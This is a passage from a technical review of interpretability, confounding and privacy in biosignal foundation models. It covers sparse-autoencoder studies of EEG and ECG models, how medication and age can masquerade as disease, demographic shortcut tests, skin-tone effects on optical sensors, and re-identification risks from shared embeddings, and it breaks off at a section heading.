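They then linked the features to five attributes: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings and ranked the features by how closely their directions lined up with the classifier's. They also altered features in this order.

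Altering a feature meant setting it to its average value in a chosen group, such as people with normal EEGs. The researchers did this to a growing fraction $f$ of the features, starting at the top of the ranking, and used two fixed probes to track the target attribute and one other attribute. Their measure of selectivity was the area between the two AUC curves,

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(\text{AUC}_{\text{other}}(f) - \text{AUC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\, df,$$

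minus the area they got by altering features in random order. If the target's AUC fell to 0.5 at once while the other stayed at 0.9 almost to the end, $\Delta$ would be close to 0.4. The whole curve matters because both probes must fail eventually. Once every feature has a fixed value, all the embeddings are identical.

Some attributes were easy to predict and could be altered selectively, including abnormality and age in the second and third layers of SleepFM and anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM. Others were easy to predict but hard to alter selectively, such as abnormality in all the example REVE layers the team presents. Sex was hard to predict in all three models, with AUCs below 0.7, so there was little information about it to remove.

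The worst failures were what Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call "wrecking-ball" interventions. When they altered the features most closely aligned with psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer, the ability to predict both medication and abnormality collapsed. The same happened with age in LaBraM's fourth layer. In such a layer, a feature strongly linked to age may also carry much of the information about disease, and measuring only its association with age would not reveal this.

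The paper's claim that age and abnormality are impossible to separate in these cases is too strong. They could be separated in later layers of SleepFM, so nothing about the brain makes separation impossible in general. Even in the layers where separation failed, the experiment tested only one SAE's features in one order, and another method might have succeeded. The successful results also need some caution, because each test tracked only one attribute besides the target, which was age when the target was abnormality and abnormality otherwise. An intervention that spared abnormality could still have damaged information about sex or medication.

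The team also trained a small network to estimate the strength of each frequency in the EEG from an embedding. It explained 77% to 82% of the variance in strength, but it could not recover the timing of the waves. In one example, the researchers took an abnormal recording and set 164 of its SleepFM features to their normal-group averages. In the network's new estimate, the excess of slow waves disappeared, the missing alpha rhythm returned, and the frequencies matched those of healthy people. The paper calls this "physical proof", but moving almost any features towards the healthy average should make the decoded result look healthier. The example has no comparison with 164 randomly chosen features.

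### CADENCE

The ECG is closer to what a watch measures. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) analysed a published ECG foundation model called CSFM. CSFM divides a ten-second, 12-lead hospital ECG into 1,200 pieces, each covering a tenth of a second of one lead, and represents each piece with 768 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE on about 9 million of these pieces from 150,000 ECGs. The SAE has 8,192 features, which the paper calls atoms, and an average of 128 are active per piece. About 21% of the features never became active ("dead" features).

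The researchers described a whole ECG by taking each feature's maximum over the 1,200 pieces, because averaging would hide a single abnormal beat. Some features were easy to locate on the trace. One responded to premature ventricular contractions and was active during the early beat and the pause after it, but not during normal beats. Its AUC for detecting recordings with such beats was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the best of the 768 original coordinates. Across 16 diagnoses, the best single feature had an average AUC of 0.88, and the best coordinate 0.78.

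A linear probe on all the features also did slightly better than one on the original embedding, with a mean AUC of 0.946 against 0.929. The researchers conclude that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. However, the features were summarised by their maxima over the ECG and the original coordinates by their averages, so the gain may come from that difference and not from the SAE. A probe on the maxima of the original coordinates would settle this.

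Without retraining, the dictionary worked on PTB-XL, a separate collection of 21,799 ECGs from another country. The best features had a mean AUC of 0.825 for cardiologists' diagnoses, compared with 0.720 for the best coordinates. A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 features and used them to predict when those features would be active in new ECGs. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.65 with the real activations. Only 2,991 of the 8,192 features were suitable for this test.

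For the intervention test, Duan and colleagues trained linear predictors on the original embeddings. For each target, they picked the feature that contributed most to the prediction and set it to zero in 80 ECGs that the predictor had confidently classed as positive. The table gives the change in the logit, the logarithm of the odds.

| Target | Change in logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
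| Left bundle branch block (a conduction fault) | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| Wide QRS complex (a prolonged main spike) | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| Age | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Death within one year | −0.27 | 0.76 |

Removing a random feature of similar strength, or one for atrial fibrillation, left these predictions unchanged.

This result is weaker than it looks because both the predictor and the SAE's reconstruction step are linear, so the equation for $\Delta\hat{y}$ applies exactly. The researchers chose the feature with the largest positive contribution, so removing it had to lower the prediction linearly. They also chose an atrial-fibrillation feature whose direction was perpendicular to the predictor's weights, so removing it could not change the prediction. These controls show that other features do not affect the same prediction, but they do not show whether the chosen feature also affects other predictions,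 which is the kind of spillover the EEG study found.

The sizes of the changes are more informative. Suppose the predictor gives someone a 95% chance of left bundle branch block, or odds of 19 to 1. Removing the most important feature multiplies those odds by 0.54, which leaves about 10 to 1, or 91%. Even this feature accounts for only part of the prediction, and the predictor still favors the diagnosis without it.

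### Comparing 450 autoencoders

A single SAE cannot show how much its features depend on the choice of model, layer or dictionary size. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) varies all three, using six ECG foundation models, including CSFM, at five depths, with five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 features. Each combination is repeated with three random seeds, for a total of 450 SAEs. The main data are PTB-XL's ECGs, with 49 measurements such as heart rate and the duration of the main spike.

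Accurate reconstruction did not guarantee clinically readable features. SAEs reconstructed HuBERT-ECG's embeddings most accurately, explaining 98.5% of the variance on average, but its best single features had an average correlation of only 0.27 with the measurements, the second lowest of the six models. ECG-JEPA had the most readable features, with an average correlation of 0.35. Larger dictionaries helped little because the share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest to 60% in the largest.

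The study also compared the SAE features with simpler alternatives, using dictionaries of 6,144 features. The table shows the average correlation with the 49 measurements in new patients. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

| Method | CSFM | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on the original embedding | 0.651 | 0.651–0.766 |
| Ridge regression on all SAE features | 0.536 | 0.536–0.677 |
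| Ridge regression on the best 16 SAE features | 0.410 | 0.410–0.535 |
| Best original coordinate | 0.301 | 0.301–0.421 |
| Best SAE feature | 0.266 | 0.265–0.342 |
| Best of 6,144 random directions | 0.190 | 0.190–0.290 |

The SAE features beat random directions in every model, so training did find something. But the best original coordinate beat the best SAE feature in all six models, even though there were eight times as many features to choose from. CADENCE reported the opposite result, and both studies tested the same model, CSFM.

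Several differences could explain the conflict. CADENCE used tenth-of-a-second pieces and took maxima, whereas the benchmark appears to use one vector per recording, which would blend brief events together. CADENCE focused on diagnoses that are present or absent, which suit a sparse feature better than the benchmark's measurements that every ECG has, such as heart rate. CADENCE also chose the best feature for each diagnosis on the test data, while the benchmark used the training data. Neither study isolates these factors. For wearables, the first difference suggests that an SAE's success may depend heavily on whether researchers apply it to short stretches or to averages.

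### Features that change between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a different dictionary, so a feature that someone has named and studied may not exist in the next one. Duan and Qiu measured this by matching features between SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In a repeat of the benchmark on 100,000 American hospital ECGs, the average cosine similarity between the directions of matched features was only 0.29 to 0.38.

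The SAEs' features may still span similar spaces, even if each SAE divides the space differently. In the same test, the spaces spanned by the most active features overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. This is well above chance, since the comparison used up to 256 features in 768 dimensions, and two random spaces of those sizes would overlap by about a third on the usual measure. CSFM had the least reproducible features of the six models but the most reproducible space, so CADENCE's findings about individual atoms are less secure than its findings about groups of them.

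Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more data would help by comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million language-model embeddings with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million, reconstruction was close to the full-data result. But for one common type of SAE, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million embeddings had a close match in the full-data SAE, compared with 29% at 50 million. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while the full-data feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

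These numbers may not carry over to body signals, but the gap between reconstruction and reproducibility probably does, so a low reconstruction error does not justify trusting a feature's name. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. If that holds for wearable models, researchers could train several SAEs and interpret only the features that recur, without losing much.

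### When a simple probe does better

In the benchmark, a plain linear probe (ridge regression on the original embedding) predicted known attributes better than every SAE-based method in all six models, and it takes less compute to train. The usual defence of SAEs is that a probe can find only what someone has labelled. *Position* (2025) makes this case in its subtitle, which recommends using SAEs to "discover unknowns". That could matter for wearables, because nobody has a full list of what a pulse wave contains. So far, though, the studies of body signals have mostly matched features to known labels, and Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that their method "verifies rather than discovers".

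SAE features may also be better than the original coordinates for changing an embedding, even where they are worse for prediction. In another experiment, Duan and Qiu altered either five SAE features or five original coordinates to shift a chosen measurement by the same amount, then recorded how much unrelated measurements moved. With CSFM, the unrelated change was 2.13 times the intended one for the coordinates and 0.94 times for the SAE features. Altering SAE features moved unrelated measurements less in all five models that qualified.

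Their spillover was still large, at 0.69 to 1.14 times the intended change. Only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements, depending on the model, could be shifted enough to count. The experiment also left out the most obvious alternative, moving the embedding along the direction a linear probe learned for the measurement. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a simple probe is better for altering embeddings as well as for reading them.

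## Whether a prediction reflects disease or something that travels with it

Altering a component can show that a heart-disease score depends on it, but the component may still reflect something that merely accompanies heart disease. Heart patients tend to be older than other people, exercise less and take different drugs. A model could predict heart disease well from any of these differences without detecting anything about the heart.

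| What the model may detect | How it passes for disease | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or build | Patients are older or heavier than the comparison group | Compare people matched on these traits |
| Medication | Patients take a drug that changes the signal | Test patients who don't take it |
| Habits | Patients smoke, drink or exercise differently | Give the baseline the same facts |
| Device or wearing pattern | Patients use other devices or leave other gaps | Match on device and wear time |
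| Identity | The same people are in the training and test data | Use a participant-disjoint split |

Wearing patterns are easy to overlook because they can show up as missing values. Apple's behavioural model receives a marker for every missing quantity. Erturk and colleagues explain that one quantity, a fitness estimate, comes from outdoor workouts, so a missing estimate suggests that the wearer doesn't exercise outdoors. That may help to predict illness, but a missing estimate would mean something different if a software update began to estimate fitness indoors.

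The recording device can also leave traces in the data. The accelerometer used in the American NHANES survey has an idle mode that suppresses small movements, so Wang and colleagues did not test Sensori's sleep measures on that survey. If researchers pooled several studies, and the one with the sickest participants used such a device, a probe could predict illness by detecting the device.

### When taking a drug counts as having the disease

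The health labels in Apple's 2026 study of components include both diseases and drugs. Katuwal and colleagues built the labels from participants' own answers, and one "yes" is enough to put someone in a group.

| Group | Conditions | Drugs that also count |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac | Heart attack, heart disease, heart failure | Beta-blockers |
| Vascular | Stroke or mini-stroke, artery disease | Anticoagulants, antiplatelets, calcium channel blockers |
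| Mental health | Depression, anxiety | Antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs, antipsychotics |
| Sleep | Sleep apnoea | Sleep medication |
| Kidney, liver and urinary | Kidney disease, liver disease, urinary disorder | Diuretics |

Including drugs makes some sense, since a prescription can reveal a condition that the participant doesn't report by name. But doctors also prescribe beta-blockers for high blood pressure, migraine, tremor and anxiety, so someone with a healthy heart who takes one for migraine counts as a cardiac case. High blood pressure belongs to a separate "cardiovascular risk" group, yet treating it can put a person in the cardiac, vascular or kidney group, depending on the drug.

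Beta-blockers slow the heart, which the pulse sensor measures directly. Suppose that 1,000 people carry the cardiac label. Of these, 500 take a beta-blocker for some other reason, 300 have heart disease and take one, and 200 have heart disease and don't. Suppose also that one component shifts by one standard deviation in everyone who takes the drug and doesn't respond to heart disease at all. Nobody in the comparison group takes a beta-blocker, because taking one would have put them in the cardiac group. The average shift between the groups is then 0.8 standard deviations, and so is the Wasserstein distance that Apple used to score components. If the activations follow bell curves, the component on its own gives an AUC of

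$$0.8 \times 0.76 + 0.2 \times 0.50 \approx 0.71.$$

The component would look clearly cardiac on a chart of components and conditions. But its AUC would be 0.50 if we compared only the 200 untreated heart patients with the healthy group.

Agreement between the two sensors wouldn't reveal the mistake. The accelerometer picks up the heart's recoil, so a slower heartbeat shows up in both signals. A component that tracks the drug could therefore have a counterpart in the other sensor's model.

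Katuwal and colleagues report results only for whole groups, so it is unclear how much of the cardiac AUC of 0.80 comes from people taking medication. Pulse embeddings carry information related to medication, since probes could predict the use of antidepressants and calcium channel blockers from them. But a probe trained to find users of a blood-pressure drug may instead be detecting high blood pressure.

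The simplest remedy is to report each disease and each drug separately. A stronger test would follow people who start taking a beta-blocker. If a component shifted within days of the first dose in people who have had heart disease for years, the shift would reflect the drug, or whatever prompted the prescription, rather than the disease.

Self-reported labels have other weaknesses. People with undiagnosed high blood pressure count as healthy. Under Apple's rules, someone who skips a question still counts as a case if they answer "yes" to another, but drops out of the analysis if they answer "no" to the rest. This inflates the share of cases, and it could distort the AUC if people who skip questions differ in health from those who answer them all.

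### What a baseline can rule out

Katuwal and colleagues predicted every health condition they tested better than a baseline of age, sex and BMI did. But the imaginary beta-blocker component would beat that baseline too, because you can't tell from someone's age, sex and BMI whether they take a drug for migraine.

An embedding might also beat the baseline by making better use of the same traits. BMI is a rough measure of body fat, and the pulse wave may reflect fat more directly. Risk may also vary nonlinearly with age. A linear baseline that includes age as a single number can fit only a steady rise or fall in the log-odds of disease. Apple's embeddings distinguish middle-aged people from both younger and older ones, so a linear classifier on them can fit a curve. A fair baseline would allow the effect of age to be nonlinear and to differ between men and women.

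A respectable score can mean very little without a baseline, such as how well age alone predicts the disease. In one set of results from Cao and colleagues, WavesFM identified people aged 50 or over with an AUC of 0.951 and people with coronary artery disease with an AUC of 0.850. If a fifth of the people without the disease were 50 or older, compared with three quarters of the people with it, knowing only whether someone had turned 50 would give an AUC of $0.5 + (0.75 - 0.20)/2 \approx 0.78$. Only 32 people had the disease, so the AUC of 0.850 is also uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

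A more demanding design gives the model the known facts together with the embeddings, and counts only the improvement over the known facts alone. Sensori's disease tests worked this way, but the known facts didn't include medication. Antipsychotic drugs can cause tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, often makes the hands shake. Sensori's gains for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which were among its largest, may therefore partly reflect treatment.

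### Predicting disease before the diagnosis

Predicting future disease removes much of the confounding by medication, because people rarely take a drug for a condition that hasn't been diagnosed. Sensori still improved the prediction of future Parkinson's disease, so the drugs used to treat it can't be the main explanation for the improvement.

Existing disease was generally easier to detect than future disease. Wang and colleagues compared Sensori with simpler movement measures on 81 conditions, testing each for both existing and future disease. Sensori scored higher on both tests for 19 conditions, on existing disease alone for 25, and on future disease alone for three. Treatment could contribute to this imbalance, as could the disability and changes in routine that follow an illness.

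A landmark analysis would extend the team's six-month exclusion by leaving out diagnoses from the first year, then the first two years, and so on. If excluding the first three years eliminated the gain for Parkinson's disease, the model would probably have been detecting early disease that doctors had missed. The team leaves this analysis to future work.

Finding undiagnosed disease would be a success for a screening tool. Excluding early cases shows how far ahead a model can predict disease, but it doesn't remove confounders that precede the disease by decades. For example, someone who develops lung disease in ten years may already have smoked for thirty, and a longer exclusion period would not remove the effect of smoking.

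### Shortcut or shared biology

Another approach is to remove information about age and sex from the embeddings and see whether the disease prediction gets worse. If it does, the model may have been using age as a stand-in for disease, which would lead it to flag healthy older people. Or ageing and the disease may affect the body in similar ways, so that removing information about age also removes some information about the disease.

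Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a test to separate these explanations and applied it to six foundation models for medical images. The images were retinal photographs, used to detect glaucoma, and chest X-rays, used to detect an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

Sharma's test starts by training a linear probe to predict the disease from frozen features. The age direction is the average features of patients aged 60 or over minus those of patients under 60, and the sex direction is the same difference between the two sexes. Sharma then deletes both directions, retrains the probe, and calls the change in AUC the erasure cost, $\Delta$. The AUC fell by 0.008 to 0.090 in all 12 combinations of model and disease.

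The next step is to pair each patient who has the disease with someone of the same sex and nearly the same age who does not, and to repeat the deletion on these pairs. Age and sex then barely predict who is ill. Deleting them should no longer reduce the probe's performance if it had been using them as a shortcut, but should still reduce it if the disease resembles ageing.

Deleting any two directions can lower the AUC a little, so Sharma also deletes directions calculated after randomly reassigning ages and sexes among the patients. The final measure is

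$$E = \Delta_{\text{matched}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{shuffled}},$$

averaged over 20 different ways of pairing the patients. The correction can change the conclusion. In an early layer of one X-ray model, deletion cost 0.023 after matching on age, which looks like shared biology. Deleting the shuffled directions cost 0.024.

In PAPILA, a small glaucoma data set whose healthy participants are younger than its patients, the performance drop disappeared after matching on age. For an enlarged heart, a drop of 0.002 to 0.008 remained after age matching, but it disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex. Sex can be predicted from X-ray features with an AUC of about 0.99, so the probe could easily use it as a shortcut. The glaucoma probes still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on age-matched eyes in PAPILA, so matching did not remove all the disease information.

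Sharma concludes that a demographic shortcut best explains all 12 losses in accuracy. That seems right for most of the lost accuracy, but the test is not very sensitive to shared biology. To check its sensitivity, Sharma shifted the features of glaucoma patients by half a standard deviation toward older age. Deletion then reduced accuracy by 0.125 across all patients, but $E$ was only −0.007, because the retrained probe recovered most of the lost information from correlated directions. The same change to the X-ray features gave an $E$ of −0.024. Since the test can't reliably detect effects smaller than 0.005, a modest overlap between disease and ageing could have gone undetected. PAPILA also had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex.

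One model encoded age less clearly than another (a probe explained 34% of the variance in age, against 65%) but lost more accuracy when Sharma deleted age and sex (0.090, against 0.057). How clearly a model encodes age is therefore a poor guide to how much its diagnoses depend on age. Retraining one of the models on PAPILA barely changed its AUC but raised the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so checking only AUC would have missed the change.

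### Applying the test to a watch

The same design would work with Apple's data. Researchers could pair each participant who reports heart disease with one of the same age, sex and BMI who doesn't, then compare how much the predictions worsen when those traits are deleted with how much they worsen when shuffled ones are deleted. If 5% of Apple's 30,000 held-out participants had a disease, there would be at most 1,500 pairs, about as many as Sharma had for an enlarged heart. Matching on smoking, device and medication as well would leave fewer pairs.

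Researchers could not match on beta-blockers using Apple's combined labels, because nobody in the comparison group takes them. They would have to use heart attack, heart disease and heart failure as the labels instead, and could then match patients who take beta-blockers with people who take them for other reasons.

Deleting a single direction may also not be enough to remove age from embeddings. Apple's embeddings appear to represent age as a curve, so deleting the difference between old and young could leave middle age detectable. Even in Sharma's images, a small neural network predicted age from one model's features almost as well after linear deletion as before, with an AUC of 0.72 both times. Katuwal and colleagues suggest suppressing components to remove learned biases without retraining the encoder. Testing whether this works requires a classifier at least as flexible as the one that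 will use the embeddings.

Shared biology may be more common in wearable data than in Sharma's results. Arteries stiffen with both normal ageing and vascular disease, so removing everything related to age could erase what a vascular test should measure.

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's embeddings, but they may be able to collect its scores. Sharma proposes two checks for this situation. The first is to correlate score with age among people without the disease, who should not score higher just because they are older. The second is to compare the AUC for everyone with the AUC for matched pairs, since the difference shows how much of the accuracy depends on demographic differences. These checks can show that a score follows age, but not whether the cause is a shortcut or shared biology.

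### The Identity Trap

Matching works only for recorded traits. People also differ in many unrecorded ways, and some of these differences may happen to correlate with the diagnosis. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) studies this problem in three models of brain recordings.

One evaluation, for example, reported 90% accuracy for a foundation model on a stress data set with 70 recordings from 17 people, but recordings from the same people were in both the training and the test data. Fourteen of the 17 had the same stress label in all their recordings, so for those 14, recognising the person was enough to give the right answer. The 90% was also the best result from four random splits, and the worst was 67%. When Lin and colleagues later made sure that nobody's recordings were in both sets, their three models scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing.

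The group then measured how much of the variation in the embeddings comes from differences between people and how much from the label. If $\bar f$ is the average embedding, and group $c$ has $n_c$ recording windows with an average of $\bar f_c$, the share is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c \lVert \bar f_c - \bar f \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f \rVert^2},$$

where the groups are either the individual people or the label categories. Across four data sets, people accounted for 18% to 59% of the variation and labels for 0.5% to 6.6%.

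Part of this gap is automatic, because there are more people than labels. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the share for people with the share expected from random numbers, and found it 13 to 89 times as large. The expected share for random numbers is the number of people minus one, divided by the number of windows minus one, so cutting each recording into more windows raises the ratio even if the share for people stays the same. The shares themselves are therefore more informative than the ratio. Retraining the models on the labels increased the share for people in all 12 combinations of model and data set, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share for the label clearly rose only in the two data sets for which earlier research had established a brain-wave marker.

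Lin and colleagues also deleted identity from the embeddings with LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a chosen attribute. In the data set that compared rest with mental arithmetic, this raised accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Each person had recordings of both states, so deleting what was constant about the person preserved the difference between the states. But in two other data sets without an established marker, deletion lowered accuracy in five of six tests.

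The experiment is impossible for Alzheimer's disease. Each person in that data set either has the disease or doesn't, so a person's diagnosis never changes, and deleting identity also deletes the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues conclude that extra recordings could not solve this, and that researchers would need independent physiological evidence that the model is responding to the disease.

Most labels in wearable research, such as diabetes, heart disease and long-term medication, rarely change while someone is in a study. Apple's participant-level objective trains the encoder to represent whatever stays constant about a person. Even when no participant appears in both the training and test sets, a model can predict illness from the kind of wrist, routine or skin that ill people more often have.

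A major advantage of wearable studies is their size. An irrelevant trait typically has a chance correlation of about 0.25 with the label in a sample of 17 people, but only about 0.006 among the 24,000 people on whom Apple fitted its classifiers. Large samples therefore remove most chance correlations, but not the systematic links between disease and age, income, smoking or treatment.

For conditions that come and go, such as infections or pregnancy, researchers could compare each wearer with themselves by subtracting the person's usual embedding and testing whether the remainder predicts the condition. LEACE can't remove identity from Apple's embeddings directly, because the differences among thousands of people would fill all 256 dimensions. Subtraction would remove the effect of stable traits such as anatomy, but not of changes that accompany the condition, such as taking a painkiller or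 staying in bed.

### How skin and body fat affect the signal

A prediction can be based on real disease and still be less accurate for some people than for others. With optical sensors, one possible cause is melanin, the main pigment in skin. It absorbs more of the green light that watches commonly use than of red or infrared light. The light passes through the pigment on its way in and again on its way out.

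A simple model of the recorded signal is

$$x(t) = T\,[B + A\,p(t)] + n(t),$$

where $T$ is the share of light that gets through the pigment, $B$ is the steady background, $A$ is the strength of the pulse $p(t)$, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and $n(t)$ is sensor noise. Apple's processing removes the average and rescales the rest, so $B$ disappears and darker skin doesn't simply make the input smaller. The noise, however, takes up a larger share of it:

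$$\text{noise share} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2A^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $A = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and no loss of light, noise accounts for 1% of the variance. If pigment halves the light on each pass, $T$ is 0.25 and the share rises to 14%. Body fat can have a similar effect by changing $A$, since it alters the thickness of the skin and its blood supply.

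A watch can compensate for darker skin by using brighter light, so the effect of skin tone depends on the device. This may help explain why some studies have found larger heart rate errors on darker skin and others no significant difference. Heart rate can also be measured from a fairly noisy signal, especially at rest. Noise more easily obscures fine details of the pulse wave, such as the dicrotic notch, so accurate heart rate readings don't guarantee that an encoder's disease predictions work equally well on all skin tones.

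The simple model does not fully explain blood oxygen readings. An oximeter measures two colours of light, divides the pulsating part of each by its steady part, and compares the results. In the equation above, $T$ would cancel, so skin tone would cause no bias. However, *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) notes that oxygen measurements during the Covid pandemic were inaccurate for patients with dark skin.

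The guide also tested whether PPG signals reveal skin tone, using recordings from 823 people with labels on the Fitzpatrick scale. This scale has six types and was originally designed to choose ultraviolet doses for white patients with skin disease. The best of three methods was 55% accurate, which the guide takes as confirmation that the signals clearly depend on skin tone.

That conclusion needs a baseline. Because the labels are subjective, the guide introduced a lenient score that counts a prediction as correct if it is at most one type away from the label. If the 55% is on this score, always answering "type III" would get 50% if all six types were equally common, and more if types II to IV made up more than half the labels. If the 55% is exact accuracy, it is more impressive, but how impressive still depends on how common the most frequent type was. Either way, an encoder that depends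 on skin tone might use it as a stand-in for ancestry, and through it for diseases that are more common in some groups. This dependence doesn't show that a health prediction is worse for darker skin.

Small differences in signal quality can greatly change the false alarm rate once a product sets an alarm threshold. Suppose healthy people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off above 2. About 2.3% of healthy people would get a false alarm. If noisier signals raised the standard deviation to 1.5 in one group, about 9.1% of its healthy members would get a false alarm. An AUC calculated for everyone together might not reveal this difference.

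### Who is missing from the data

Volunteers for wearable studies differ from the general population. Everyone in Apple's Heart and Movement Study owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that women, older adults and racial and ethnic minorities are underrepresented in it. Wang and colleagues note that UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank attract healthier volunteers, so frail people and those with severe or multiple illnesses may be missing. Even in a large study, a model's accuracy for these groups is uncertain.

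*Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) tested AI-PPG Age, a model trained on 212,231 people from UK Biobank, on 906 surgical patients in the VitalDB dataset. The model predicted ages between 38 and 67 for everyone, whatever their real age. Its average error was 11.50 years, barely better than the 11.91 years from always guessing the average age. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, which fits this narrow range. But the pulse during surgery also differs from that of a healthy volunteer, so the age range of the training data may not be the only cause.

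In the same benchmark, a linear probe fitted to VitalDB patients did better, with an error of 8.22 years from Pulse-PPG embeddings and demographics combined. The embeddings alone gave an error of 9.28 years, slightly better than the 9.59 from demographics with heart rate and its variability. Even the best version was least accurate at the extremes, where it underestimated the oldest patients' ages and overestimated the youngest patients'. It explained 52% of the variance in age, and a model like that will typically estimate someone 30 years older than average as only about 16 years older.

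Researchers can't measure such differences if they don't know who the participants are. Samsung trained HiMAE on data from seven kinds of device in the United States, Brazil, Bangladesh and South Korea, partly to reduce bias, but Lee and colleagues report having no demographic information about individual participants. Recruiting in four countries probably adds variety, but without that information nobody can check how many older or dark-skinned people were in the training data, or whether the model reconstructs their signals equally well.

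Researchers could still test the finished encoder on other people whose age, sex, skin tone and build are known, but the test would have to be large. If the AUC is around 0.80 in two groups, measuring the difference in AUC between them to within 0.05 takes about 220 people with the disease in each group. For a disease that affects 5% of people, that means about 4,400 participants per group.

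## Identity and private attributes in the embeddings

A company that shares embeddings but withholds the recordings can still expose its users, even though nobody can read a pulse wave from 256 numbers. Participant-level training places one person's recordings close together, so the embeddings can identify that person like a fingerprint. They also contain the traits that linear probes can predict. An attacker could exploit this in several ways, each requiring different information.

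| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker learns | Evidence from wearable encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | An unnamed embedding and a reference sample from a known person | Whose embedding it is | Small tests, one with 35 people |
| Attribute inference | An embedding, plus labelled embeddings from other people | Sex, smoking, medication and so on | Many probe studies, some with thousands of people |
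| Membership inference | A person's recording and access to the encoder's output | Whether that person's data helped to train the encoder | Apparently none; the tests used ECG and EEG models |

### Linking an embedding to a person

If two unnamed embeddings are very similar, they probably come from the same person, but an attacker still doesn't know who that is. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for singling out a person's data without linking it to a name. To identify the person, the attacker needs a reference sample, which is a recording or embedding already tied to a name. Linking an embedding to a name could therefore be easy for a watch maker with user accounts, or for anyone with a leaked copy of the company's data.

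The reference sample could also be a video of the person's face, filmed during the wearable recording. *PPG as a Bridge* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that unlocks wearables by comparing their pulse signal with the pulse visible in a simultaneous video of the user's face. In a study with 33 people, its balanced accuracy was 95.5%. In principle, someone with a video of a known person could use the same method to find that person's pulse among unnamed recordings made at the same time. The study compared pulse signals directly, so it doesn't show that this would work with embeddings.

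The best evidence on pulse foundation models is the 35-person recognition test described earlier, in which the top encoders were almost perfect. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios*, tested recognition under harder conditions with a small, purpose-built network. The network compares a six-second pulse segment with a stored template and decides whether both come from the same person.

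In the first study, 28 people wore wrist sensors during ten activities, including sitting, walking and jumping. A version of the system without quality checks had an AUC of 0.98 for recordings at rest, but 0.82 when the test included movement. The full system discarded about three quarters of the samples as unreliable and reached an AUC of 0.992 on the samples it kept.

Recognition also got worse over time. In a second study with 32 people, the AUC was 0.823 one day after the template was recorded, and the best model had an AUC of 0.729 after three days. (The paper also reports an equal error rate of 5.3% and an AUC of 0.814 after two days. These can't both be right, because an equal error rate that low implies an AUC of at least 0.947² ≈ 0.90.) Apple's encoders may lose less accuracy over time, since their training matches recordings from different days, but Apple has not reported testing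 this.

An attacker may be unable to find someone in a large database even with a network that has a high AUC in a small group. Tang and colleagues also tested their network on fingertip recordings from about 1,400 hospital patients. At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine matches, it accepted 3% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one segment with templates from 100,000 people would produce about 3,000 false matches. An attacker with many recordings of the target could do much better, because errors that vary between recordings would partly cancel out.

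Raw movement data may be easier to link to individuals. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, report that the WristPrint study re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of wrist accelerometer data. *Slice it up* (2023) describes what appears to be the same study as covering 353 people and 190,078 hours. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, applied a walking-based method to 15,000 people with up to seven days of data each and found it highly predictive. Apple's accelerometer encoder uses minutes when the wearer is still, so it can't rely on gait, but Nebeker and colleagues report that WristPrint also found identifying patterns in stationary activities.

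*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) is the most comprehensive review of the subject and covers 72 studies. Rates of correct identification ranged from 86% to 100%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *De-identified studies are not as anonymous as some may think*. But MobiHealthNews notes that most of the studies used EEG, ECG or motion sensors, so the review provides less evidence about pulse signals. It also covers biometric signals rather than embeddings, and an encoder may discard some of the identifying detail in those signals.

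Linking an embedding to a person can fail even with a reference sample from that person. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, an audit of brain-wave encoders, Tai (2026) assigned each embedding to the person whose average embedding was closest. The match was correct 95% of the time for one encoder with 20 people, but 20% of the time for another encoder on sleep recordings from 13 people, where guessing would be correct about 8% of the time.

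### Inferring what someone never disclosed

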